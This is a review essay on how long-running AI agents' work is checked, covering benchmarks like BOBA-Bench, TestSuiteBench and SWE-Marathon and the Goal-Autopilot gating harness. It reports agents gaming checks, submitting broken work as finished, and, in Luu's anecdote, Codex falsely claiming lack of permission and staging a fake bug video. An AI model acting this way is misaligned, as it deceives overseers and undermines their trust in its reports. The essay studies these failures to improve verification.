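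The refutation was part of a larger release by OpenAI. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics, counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. The post also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because Lean has had a bug that could let it accept a false proof.

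### Attacks and rebuilt programs

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer should be unable to forge. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a mathematical weakness in it. The work took 60 hours and, according to Willison (2026) in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, cost $100,000.

The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving a strength of, say, 128 bits would cut the work of breaking a key from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. Researchers can check an attack like this by running it on a smaller version of the scheme, where they already know the secret key, and by counting the steps it would need at full size. To be an improvement, it must need fewer steps than the best attack known so far.

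These 60 hours were not unsupervised, however. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes the published prompts, in which a person kept pushing the model to continue. In one, the person complained that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. In another, the person wrote, "no we don't want to change the targets". A check can reject an attack that doesn't work, but it doesn't stop a model from giving up or choosing an easier problem.

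Players of old video games have the finished game but not its source code. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct this code, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explained that the work suits agents because software can automatically compare the result with the original game.

In the strictest version of this work, the new code must compile to exactly the same machine instructions as the original. An agent can check one function at a time, and an exact match guarantees the same behavior. It doesn't show whether a person could understand the reconstructed code, even though people usually wanted the code so that they could understand it.

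A weaker check compares only the behavior of the original program and the new one. Meta's benchmark ProgramBench, released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation. The agent has six hours and up to 1,000 steps to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests grade the result.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised version of the benchmark, notes that on the original version, four leading agents spent between 23% and 34% of their actions trying things out. They had to work out much of the specification this way because the documentation left gaps. An agent can learn about any part of a reference program's behavior by running it, but only if it thinks to test that part.

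### A search that needed a laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Software can compare a DNA sequence with known ones, but the final check, finding out what the enzymes do, requires laboratory experiments. CNN reported in October that their function was still unknown.

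CNN also quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had worked on a similar unpublished finding in Copenhagen and suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the run is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone.

The search was useful even without a final check because it produced a candidate for biologists to test. Going without that check works better for a search than for a program, because a worthless candidate does not affect the others, while a mistake in a compiler can spoil any code later built on it. The agents could run for 21 hours without knowing what the enzymes did because they were not yet trying to use them.

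### Undetected failures and selected successes

The software trainer Jason Gorman thinks that many reports of successful long runs describe failures that nobody noticed, which he calls "silent failing" in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026). He recommends mutation testing, or deliberately breaking a program to check whether its tests fail. In his experience, this usually reveals a high chance that the code is broken without its owners realizing. He cites Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's browser as products that "didn't work".

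That is a fair description of the browser code Cursor first published, because nobody could compile it. It is too harsh on the compiler, which can build Linux, and Carlini himself reported its main limitations. But Gorman was right to suspect hidden errors. Regehr's tests showed that the compiler had been mistranslating programs that its own tests did not include.

The objection doesn't apply to the mathematical results, since Lean checks every step of a proof, or to an exact match with a game's machine code. It doesn't apply to the attack on HAWK either, but for a different reason. HAWK's designers had the most reason to find a flaw in the attack, yet they accepted it, and PostQuantum.com reported that they withdrew the scheme the next day. The objection partly applies to Spotify's changes, because a component with few tests can pass the checks and still be broken.

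Gorman could reply that he was talking about ordinary software, and his case is stronger there. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), he argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is equally hard. He expects that checks that good would cost more than the longer runs are worth.

Regehr's work on the compiler is a narrow counterexample. On programs from his second tool, 11 fixes cut the failure rate from about 5% to probably less than 0.002%. Regehr had a program that could generate unlimited tests with known answers, which most software lacks. Where such a check exists, making software very reliable can take little work.

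These cases also make agents look more capable in general than they are, because people choose checkable projects for demonstrations. Lin picked a browser partly because web standards specify it well and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Amazon had a swarm of agents write software that imitates its own cloud services, so the originals already existed for comparison. The agents made 29,684 changes in the first three weeks (Willison, 2026). Even if agents did equally good work on business strategy, a company would have trouble proving it publicly.

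Companies also publish their successes more often than their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would really cost $20,000.

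Some accounts do report part of this effort. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion output tokens during the Navier–Stokes effort, 170 billion of them on other problems. Anthropic had a research version of Claude try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. Its first 650 ideas all failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known values. Claude found a new lower bound but not a proof.

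This kind of selection does not weaken the mathematical results, because a valid proof stays valid however many attempts came before it. But a list of successes can't establish a success rate or show that the checks caused the successes. Comparisons within one project are more informative. Spotify says that without its feedback loops, agents often produce code that doesn't work, though it gives no figures. Selection can't explain why Carlini's 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel and started making progress once he gave them a better check.

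## How undetected mistakes build up over a run

The case for external checks starts from the premise that undetected mistakes build up over a run. Simple arithmetic shows how fast they could build up, and two benchmarks from late 2026 measure whether they do.

### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose a task has n steps and each step fails with probability e. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

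(1 − e)^n

An agent with a 5% chance of failing at each step has about an even chance of getting through 14 steps without a failure, and an 8% chance of getting through 50.

Now suppose a check follows each step. If the check catches a share c of the failures, and the agent repairs a share r of those, the rate of failures that survive is

e(1 − cr)

When the check catches 90% of failures and the agent repairs all of those, the share of steps that leave a mistake behind falls from 5% to 0.5%. The run then has an even chance of containing at least one uncorrected mistake after about 138 steps instead of 14. The reduction depends on the share of failures caught multiplied by the share of those repaired, so even a perfect check doesn't lower the rate if the agent can't fix what the check finds.

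The formula assumes that every step fails at the same rate, whatever happened before it, and that one surviving failure spoils the whole run. It overestimates the chance of a successful run if early mistakes make later ones more likely, and underestimates it if agents often find and repair old mistakes. It also leaves out the possibility that a check may reject correct work or that an agent may break something else during a repair.

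### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's time-horizon data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the 50% horizon, which here is also the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggests that this happens because longer tasks contain more steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

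The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Agents therefore failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a reanalysis of METR's data convinced him that a more flexible curve was better:

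p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

The choice of curve matters most at very high success rates. For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's formula with β = 1 gives a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes, the half-life model gives about 35 minutes, and k = 0.6 gives about 2 minutes. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain".

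Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a run. Each point on such a curve comes from different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape as a falling failure rate. If the rate did fall, long runs would benefit, because an agent that got through the first few hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next few.

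Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, a drop of 27 points from 100%. Yet its success rate would fall only from 37% on seven-hour tasks to 36% on eight-hour tasks. The agent would seem to become more reliable as it worked, even though its failure rate never changed within any task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao notes that another team used METR's repeated runs to estimate k and got a value above 1, which would mean that the failure rate rises during a task. That conclusion still assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

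Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second small model showed a larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the effect. The same steps can therefore become harder because the task is longer, even before any mistakes build up.

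### Twenty requests in a row

METR's data record only whether an agent completed a whole task, so they can't show where in the run it went wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) checked the agent's work after every step without telling it the result.

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made and wrote tests for. The median change affected three files and 73 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the description of each request from the developers' tests, which the agents never saw.

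An agent worked on the first request until it judged the work finished, then submitted it. A separate program ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. Whatever the result, the agent then received the next request in a new conversation. It had no memory of its earlier work and had to build on the code it had left behind. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Chains without any failure on the way |
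|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 67% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 52% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73% | 51% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 45% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 44% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 39% | 28% |

On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. They completed 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking something that had worked.

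The compounding formula explains the 39%. At a 95% success rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 36%. Cuadron and Gupta also found that when a chain had no failures so far, the next request failed 3–6% of the time, depending on the model. Assuming that each model's rate stays constant predicts its share of failure-free chains to within three percentage points.

The 51% is higher because it depends only on the final code. A chain counts as complete if everything passes after the twentieth request, even if the agent made mistakes earlier and repaired them.

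Much of the drop in completed requests, from 95% to 66–84% within chains, comes from counting the same mistake several times. If an agent fails the fifth request and never repairs the fault, the sixth and seventh also count as incomplete. Across all models, 73% of requests ended with everything passing, 9% produced a new failure, and the other 18% failed only because of an older mistake. If a quarter of requests had failed independently, only about one chain in 300 would have had no failures.

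In these records, later steps sometimes exposed earlier mistakes that the agent then repaired, as the main objection to the premise predicts, but this did not happen often. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, 27% later passed again, usually within one or two requests. About a fifth of the chains with a failure ended with all tests passing.

In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, usually something it had built for an earlier request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol added three decorators (a Python shorthand for attaching behavior to a function) to a library for command-line programs. The next request was for a way to combine them.

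The agent had no memory of the earlier request and saw in the project's history that the decorators were new. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote them. The decorators now worked in combination and the new test passed, but two of them no longer worked alone and stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but for 59% of the requests they failed, they had submitted after a test run with no failures.

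### The agent's own code and its mistakes

Agents might do worse on long chains because their code is hard to extend or because it contains mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta separated the two explanations.

They first gave each model the same request on two versions of a project, both of which passed all the tests so far. The developers had written one version, and the model had written the other, retrying each request until its code passed. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged one percentage point lower on the model's own code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points.

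Agent-written code is about as good to build on as human code when both pass the same tests, at least over the 14 or so requests that the comparison covered. Tests may not reveal a slower decline in code quality. The comparison also had to exclude cases where a model never completed all the earlier requests, so it is probably weighted toward easier projects.

The other experiment began with requests that an agent had submitted as complete although its work failed the hidden tests. Five models continued to the next request without being told about the failure. Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of that next request's own tests, so that the old mistake wouldn't count twice. The models failed 22–30% of these requests, compared with 4–17% when the previous request had passed, an average increase of 18 percentage points.

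Part of that rise could come from the requests themselves, because difficult requests may follow one another. Three of the models therefore tried the same requests on the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failed on code with an undetected mistake | Failed on the developers' code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 14% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 6% | 19 |

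This is the best evidence so far that undetected mistakes cause further mistakes, because the model and the request are the same in both columns. The evidence is weaker for Fable 5, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 20 points, so its result could be due to chance.

Several mistakes appear to be worse than one, since the odds of failing the next request roughly doubled with each additional unrepaired mistake. This is weaker evidence than the matched comparison because chains with many mistakes also tend to be the hardest.

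### What one message changes

In another experiment, after each failed request except the last, the agent received a short message that external verification had failed, with an instruction to fix the code but no explanation of what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request arrived.

The message raised the share of completed chains for all ten models, from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and was statistically clear for seven models. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the missing memory, because the agent had to work out what its own code did before repairing it.

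With realistic numbers, the formula fits both the gain and the damage. The hidden tests catch every failure that the benchmark counts, so c is 1. In a related experiment, where the agent continued in the same conversation, five models repaired 29–45% of their failed requests after one message. With e at 5%, a run would then reach even odds after 19 to 25 steps, compared with 14 without any check. Even perfect detection adds only 5 to 11 steps if the agent repairs so few of its mistakes.

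More informative messages led to more repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30% of its failed requests when the message only rejected the work, and 46% when it also named the tests that failed. Sending the less informative message up to eight times raised the 30% to 54%, with most of the gain in the first four rounds.

Starting a new conversation on the same broken code, without a message about the failure, did not help the three models tested this way. Being told of the failure therefore made the difference, not just taking a second look at the project. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as when there had been no mistake. That comparison may make repairs look more effective than they are, since the mistakes that agents fix are probably in easier projects.

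The experiments also tested a check that sometimes rejects correct work. In continuing conversations, two models lost at most 2 points of completion when the check wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions. When it rejected half of them, most of the check's benefit disappeared. An imperfect check can therefore still be useful if it catches real failures and rarely rejects correct work.

### Models as reviewers

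A second agent could supply the missing message if it could tell whether the first agent's work was correct. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by collecting 109 failed implementations from each of the ten models and pairing each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run tests.

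The models judged implementations correctly 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of those by other models.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, catching about 23% of wrong implementations and rejecting 8% of correct ones. Suppose an agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps used such a reviewer after every step and repaired 40% of the mistakes it caught. The run would reach even odds of containing an unrepaired mistake after 15 steps, instead of 14 without the reviewer.

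This result does not necessarily contradict the Salesforce project, where 30 reviews by fresh sessions produced seven critical findings. Those reviews only had to find some faults, not show that none remained. The mistakes in BOBA-Bench were also hard to catch, because the agent that made each one had already missed it. A reviewer might do better on an ordinary mix of work, where some errors are obvious.

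### How far to trust the benchmark

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain. The requests also depend on each other less than the word "chain" suggests. In the median chain, the longest sequence in which each request used something introduced by an earlier one was six requests long.

A more serious problem is that the hidden tests stand in for what a user wants. Models wrote the task descriptions and other models checked them, but no human has reviewed them yet. If a description leaves out something that the tests require, an agent can do exactly what it was asked and still fail them.

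This seems to have happened fairly often. One AI judge examined all 4,787 failures, and a second re-ran the 1,733 that the first couldn't classify or suspected were the benchmark's fault. The second judge blamed the tests in 795 cases, about one in six of all failures, because they were stricter than the description or contradicted it. These labels are uncertain, since two AI judges in an earlier round chose the same label only 55% of the time.

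If the judge is right, the true failure rate is lower than the reported one, and the results are partly unfair to the reviewers. A reviewer who accepted work that met the description would be counted as wrong if a test required something else. But the reported rate could also be too low, because the tests cannot detect damage to behavior they don't cover.

The matched comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem. When a model attempts the same request on broken and correct code, the same tests grade both attempts, so an unfair test should affect both.

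### Multi-step SWE and larger steps

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents much larger steps. Their benchmark has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. As in BOBA-Bench, each step begins with the code the agent left at the end of the previous step, and mostly hidden tests grade the result.

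On Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 57% of the steps but passed every step in only 18.5% of tasks. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. On BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56% of chains without a failure, even though those chains had 20 requests and the median Multi-step SWE task has eight steps. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a run will succeed, because a few very demanding steps can be riskier than many small ones.

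Across all models, steps passed 70% of the time after a step that passed, but only 14% of the time after one that failed. Much of this gap could have causes other than mistakes leading to more mistakes. Steps that follow a failure come disproportionately from weak models and hard tasks, where failure is more likely anyway. Most of the tests also recheck earlier behavior, so an old mistake can make a new step fail even if the agent did the new work correctly.

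Zeng and colleagues have not yet separated these causes by running a comparison in which each step starts from correct code. But the timing of the failures suggests that difficulty matters a lot. In the first fifth of a task, when there was little or no earlier work for mistakes to build up in, Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far in only 55% of runs. The first step can also be the largest. In one task it is a complete PHP interpreter, which took about 37,000 lines in the benchmark's own solution.

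Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Steps with such a report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. An unsupervised run that relies on the agent's own report would therefore often continue from broken work.

In another 26% of failed steps, however, the agent reported a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. These failures don't support the claim that agents mainly lack checks, because the agent had already identified a problem. It needed more persistence, more ability, or a harness that would prevent it from stopping.

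Zeng and colleagues also compared successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same steps and found that the successful ones had often used an independent check. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, one Opus 5.5 run found and built a public set of conformance tests, then fixed the bugs they exposed. A failed run by Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. These are selected examples from different models, so better checking may have been a sign of a more capable agent as well as a cause of success.

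### Missing checks or harder steps

BOBA-Bench gives a rough idea of how much damage comes from building on undetected mistakes. About a third of the failures were the first in their chain, so no earlier failure could have caused them. Only 40% happened on code that still contained a known failure.

Many of those failures would have happened anyway. In the matched comparison, the three models failed an average of 25% of requests on broken code and 11% on correct code, so a little over half of their failures on broken code happened because the code was already broken. If that share holds for all ten models, building on old mistakes caused a little under a quarter of all new failures. This estimate is crude because it applies results from three models and a selected set of requests to the whole benchmark.

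An undetected mistake can ruin a run without causing any others. In a chain of 20 requests, one unrepaired mistake leaves the final code faulty even if the other 19 requests go perfectly. In BOBA-Bench, mistakes build up mainly because they stay in the code, and secondarily because they lead to new ones. A check at the end would catch both the original mistakes and the ones they caused, but a check after each step would also prevent the new ones and make it easier to find where the first mistake was made.

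Later requests were also somewhat harder. Among chains with no earlier failures, the failure rate averaged 3.7% over the first five requests and 5.3% over the last five. Undetected mistakes can't easily explain this rise, because everything the hidden tests covered still worked. But the codebases had grown and contained more earlier work for the agent to break.

Lost memory may matter more than either. Cuadron and Gupta also ran some models through a whole chain in a single conversation. Fable 5 then passed every request in 66% of chains, compared with 36% on its first attempts when each request began a new conversation. GPT-6 Astra rose from 36% to 52%. They caution that the two sets of runs are not interchangeable, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the difference fits the decorator example, where the agent broke a feature because it no longer knew that anyone had asked for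 that feature.

Tests can partly replace that memory. In one version of the experiment on correct code, the developers' tests for earlier requests stayed in the project, where the agent could read and run them. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests. Some of that gain came from hints in the tests about names and conventions, which would also have helped a new programmer on the project.

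## Whether agents can check their own work

A coding agent can check its own work by writing tests from the specification or by reviewing what it has finished. Neither worked reliably in BOBA-Bench. Agents often submitted faulty code that had passed their own tests, and the best reviewing model caught only about 23% of wrong implementations. If agents could do much better, long runs would need fewer external checks.

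### How a self-check repeats a mistake

In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison describes the ability to execute code as the defining characteristic of a coding agent. Running the code shows what the program does, but the agent still has to decide what it should do. If the agent misread the specification, it can write tests that check for the same wrong answer its program gives, and its own review can miss the error for the same reason.

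Dan Luu had agents write software for Zstd, a file-compression format, from its published specification (*agentic testing*, 2026). Agents often got the order of the bits wrong, because Zstd reverses it between writing and reading. In one run, the agent recognised this risk, worked out the answer again separately, audited its code and wrote a test. The test passed even though the program had the order backwards, because the test's input was a palindrome, like 0110, which is the same in both directions.

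### Test suites written from a specification

Mutation testing, the method Gorman recommends, can measure how well a test suite catches mistakes. It involves running the suite on many copies of a correct program, each with one fault added. The suite detects a faulty copy, or mutant, if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

At one point, for example, Zstd software has to calculate a number from two bytes, a and b:

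a + 256b + 32,512

A mutant might replace the last plus sign with a bitwise OR, which combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying. For a = 10 and b = 0, the original and the mutant both give 32,522, so a test with those inputs misses the fault. With b = 1, the correct answer is 32,778, but the mutant still gives 32,522. Many of Luu's agents made this mistake in their own programs.

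In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used mutation testing to find out whether agents can write a complete test suite from a specification alone. They took 165 open-source command-line applications from ProgramBench, each with a large set of reference tests. A coding agent turned each application's tests into a specification, typically about 5,600 words long. Other agents then made an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking a single requirement.

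The agents being evaluated saw only the description and had up to six hours. Egashira and colleagues first discarded any test that failed on the correct program, since such a test would also "detect" every mutant. The reference tests detect all the mutants, so a perfect score was possible. In a separate exercise, the same agents wrote the application itself from the same description.

| Model | Mutants detected | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program | Cost per test suite |
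|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best agents could build programs that passed over 90% of the reference tests, but the tests they wrote themselves missed almost half or more of the mutants.

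Misunderstanding the description was a minor cause of the low mutation score. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program to see how it behaved, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Most of the surviving mutants were missed because no test used an input that would have exposed them. By contrast, the mostly small models that Chen and colleagues studied chose good inputs but worked out the wrong expected outputs.

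Some suites were too small. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contained, and its scores fell as descriptions got longer. Suite size explains less of Opus 5's result, because Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contained and still missed 44.5% of mutants.

The tests also left out combinations and checked some results too loosely. According to its description, one command in the code-search tool ast-grep accepts several files. One mutant ignored the second file. Opus 5 detected it by testing with two files, while Sol tested with one. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus 5 missed it because its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the tool's commands.

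A second model would not have helped much. Opus 5's test suite alone detected 54% of all mutants, and when Egashira and colleagues combined it with the suites of Sol and Gemini, the share rose to 59%.

These scores probably understate how well agents' tests catch ordinary bugs, which often break several things at once. Egashira and colleagues designed the mutants to be hard to notice, and 73% of them fail only one reference test, though a typical application has several hundred. Tests from other sources also miss many errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that one in five AI-written bug fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests was wrong.

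The benchmark is easier than real work in two other ways. First, another agent planted the faults, whereas an agent testing its own program is more likely to overlook a fault that came from its own misreading. Second, the descriptions were unusually thorough, because Egashira and colleagues kept revising them until they caused few errors. On 30 applications whose developers had written extensive documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's description and 4.0% with the developers' documentation. About a quarter of the tests it wrote from the documentation failed on the correct program.

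### Asking agents to check more carefully

Many of these weaknesses look like a lack of thoroughness, so instructions to test harder might fix them. Luu ran GPT-5.6 Sol 160 times under each of 30 conditions, including a control with no instructions about testing. A run counted as correct only if the finished Zstd program passed every hidden test.

None of the instructions did much better than the others, and agents given no instructions about testing were correct more often than average. Asking for test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code, doubled the number of tests and lowered the success rate. Luu found that those agents more often wrote tests that avoided the hard cases.

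Agents told to use formal proof tools mostly proved things that were unlikely to be wrong. One proof assumed that three numbers lay within a certain range and then concluded the same thing.

Agents told to compare several implementations never wrote two complete ones. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both versions.

Of 160 agents told to audit their finished code, 152 did so, and 151 reported a problem and changed something. A review that almost always finds a problem gives little information about whether the code was right. The audited programs were correct about as often as those written without instructions. They did best of all at the highest reasoning effort and worse than average at medium effort, but Luu doubts either result is reliable. The 42 runs in which the agent gave the audit to a separate agent did worse,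 though agents may have asked for help mainly when they were already in trouble.

A few runs show that the models can test well when they happen to use the right method. Of 160 agents told to test with random inputs, only 10 generated inputs structured like real Zstd files, and five of those agents found real bugs. The other agents mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected immediately.

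Luu's own short set of instructions got the highest score. It told agents to list likely mistakes before they began and to choose test inputs for which a correct program and an incorrect one would give different answers. It also told them to work out risky parts again in a fresh session, but they almost never did, so the experiment hardly tested that advice. These results come from one model and one kind of program, and Luu warns against reading much into the ranking.

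### Self-checking on very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 much larger tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. The paper estimated that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had 2 to 10 hours. It tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts per task. Attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

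Most tasks came with some tests that the agent could run, but stricter hidden tests decided the result. One agent, extending a program that runs WebAssembly code, wrote its own test loop, saw "34212 passed, failed=0" and submitted the work. The loop was right about the cases it checked, but it had silently accepted invalid programs that the official tests required the software to reject.

In another attempt, the agent writing the C compiler correctly found that 2 of the 780 visible tests failed, but submitted the compiler as final anyway.

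It is hard to say how much poor self-checking contributed to the failures overall. GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failed attempts, from half of the tasks, and chose one main cause for each: code that did not work (42%), running out of time (31%), gaming the check (15%), stopping early (8%) or poor self-checking (4%). However, it also found some weakness in the agent's own checking in 524 of the 526 attempts.

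The 4% is too low an estimate because most agents that submit broken code believing it is finished are counted under broken code, even though they also failed to check it. The 524 is too high because nearly any failed attempt could have used a better check. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a label this common can't distinguish one failure from another. A perfect check might have changed nothing for the agents that ran out of time, since many of them hadn't finished the work. The strongest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are also a generation older than the best ones in TestSuiteBench.

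### Made-up evidence

These agents at least reported their tests accurately, but Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes one that did not. In 2025 Luu asked Codex to find which change had introduced a bug in a program's interface. Codex named several changes that could not have been responsible, and then a plausible one. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove this theory, it said it had written a test and confirmed the change as the cause.

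Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a simpler browser setup. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to make the bug appear.

This anecdote shows that asking an agent for evidence is a weak safeguard if the agent also produces the evidence. Codex supplied a video of running code, which is more than most users ask for, and only an independent attempt to reproduce the bug exposed the problem. Because this is a single case involving an older model, it doesn't show how often this happens.

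### Letting a gate decide what the agent may report

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) takes the decision about success away from the agent. A model turns the user's goal into a series of steps, each with a gate, which is a command the harness can run that either passes or fails. The harness starts a fresh session for each piece of work and runs the gate afterwards. It reports success only when every gate has run and passed. If a gate keeps failing, the run stalls and records why.

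Deng proves that a run which reports success has met its goal, provided that three conditions hold:

1. Soundness: when a gate passes, the requirement it stands for is really met.
2. Enforcement: no route to "done" avoids the gates.
3. Coverage: meeting all the requirements is enough to meet the goal.

If the requirements are g₁ to gₙ and the goal is G, the coverage condition is

g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G

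If an agent reports success, enforcement guarantees that every gate passed. Soundness then guarantees that every requirement is met, and coverage guarantees that meeting them all achieves the goal.

Ordinary code can guarantee enforcement, but soundness and coverage raise the original problem again. Suppose the goal is a function that sorts any list, and the gate tests it on 20 lists. If the requirement is "sorts any list", soundness fails because the function can pass the gate without meeting the requirement. Narrowing the requirement to "sorts these 20 lists" makes the gate sound, but coverage then fails. Either way, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the function will sort any other list. A suite that misses 44.5% of mutants would be a poor gate for the same reason, and so would the test Codex claimed to have run for Luu.

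Deng's early trials had failures of this kind. One goal asked for a file called hello.py, and the model wrote gates for hellopy.py. Another asked for a function that rejected five kinds of dangerous file path, and the model wrote a single gate that tested only whether the function ever raised an error. In both cases the agent passed the gates and the harness reported success. Deng then added an audit that compares the wording of the goal with the gates before the run starts, followed by a second model that looks for missing requirements.

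With the audit in place, Deng ran 70 tasks five times with each of three models, for a total of 1,050 runs. Fifty of the tasks were real bug reports from open-source projects. The system falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs. On the same tasks, StateFlow, a similar system without enforced gates, did so in 25.05% of runs.

That difference is less impressive than it looks, because 928 of Goal-Autopilot's 1,050 runs stalled, 866 of them because the audit rejected the plan before the agent did any work. Goal-Autopilot reported success only about 90 times, and 10 of those reports, roughly one in nine, were false. Nearly half of StateFlow's reports of success were false. Goal-Autopilot solved none of the real bug reports, and all five times it reported success on them, it was wrong.

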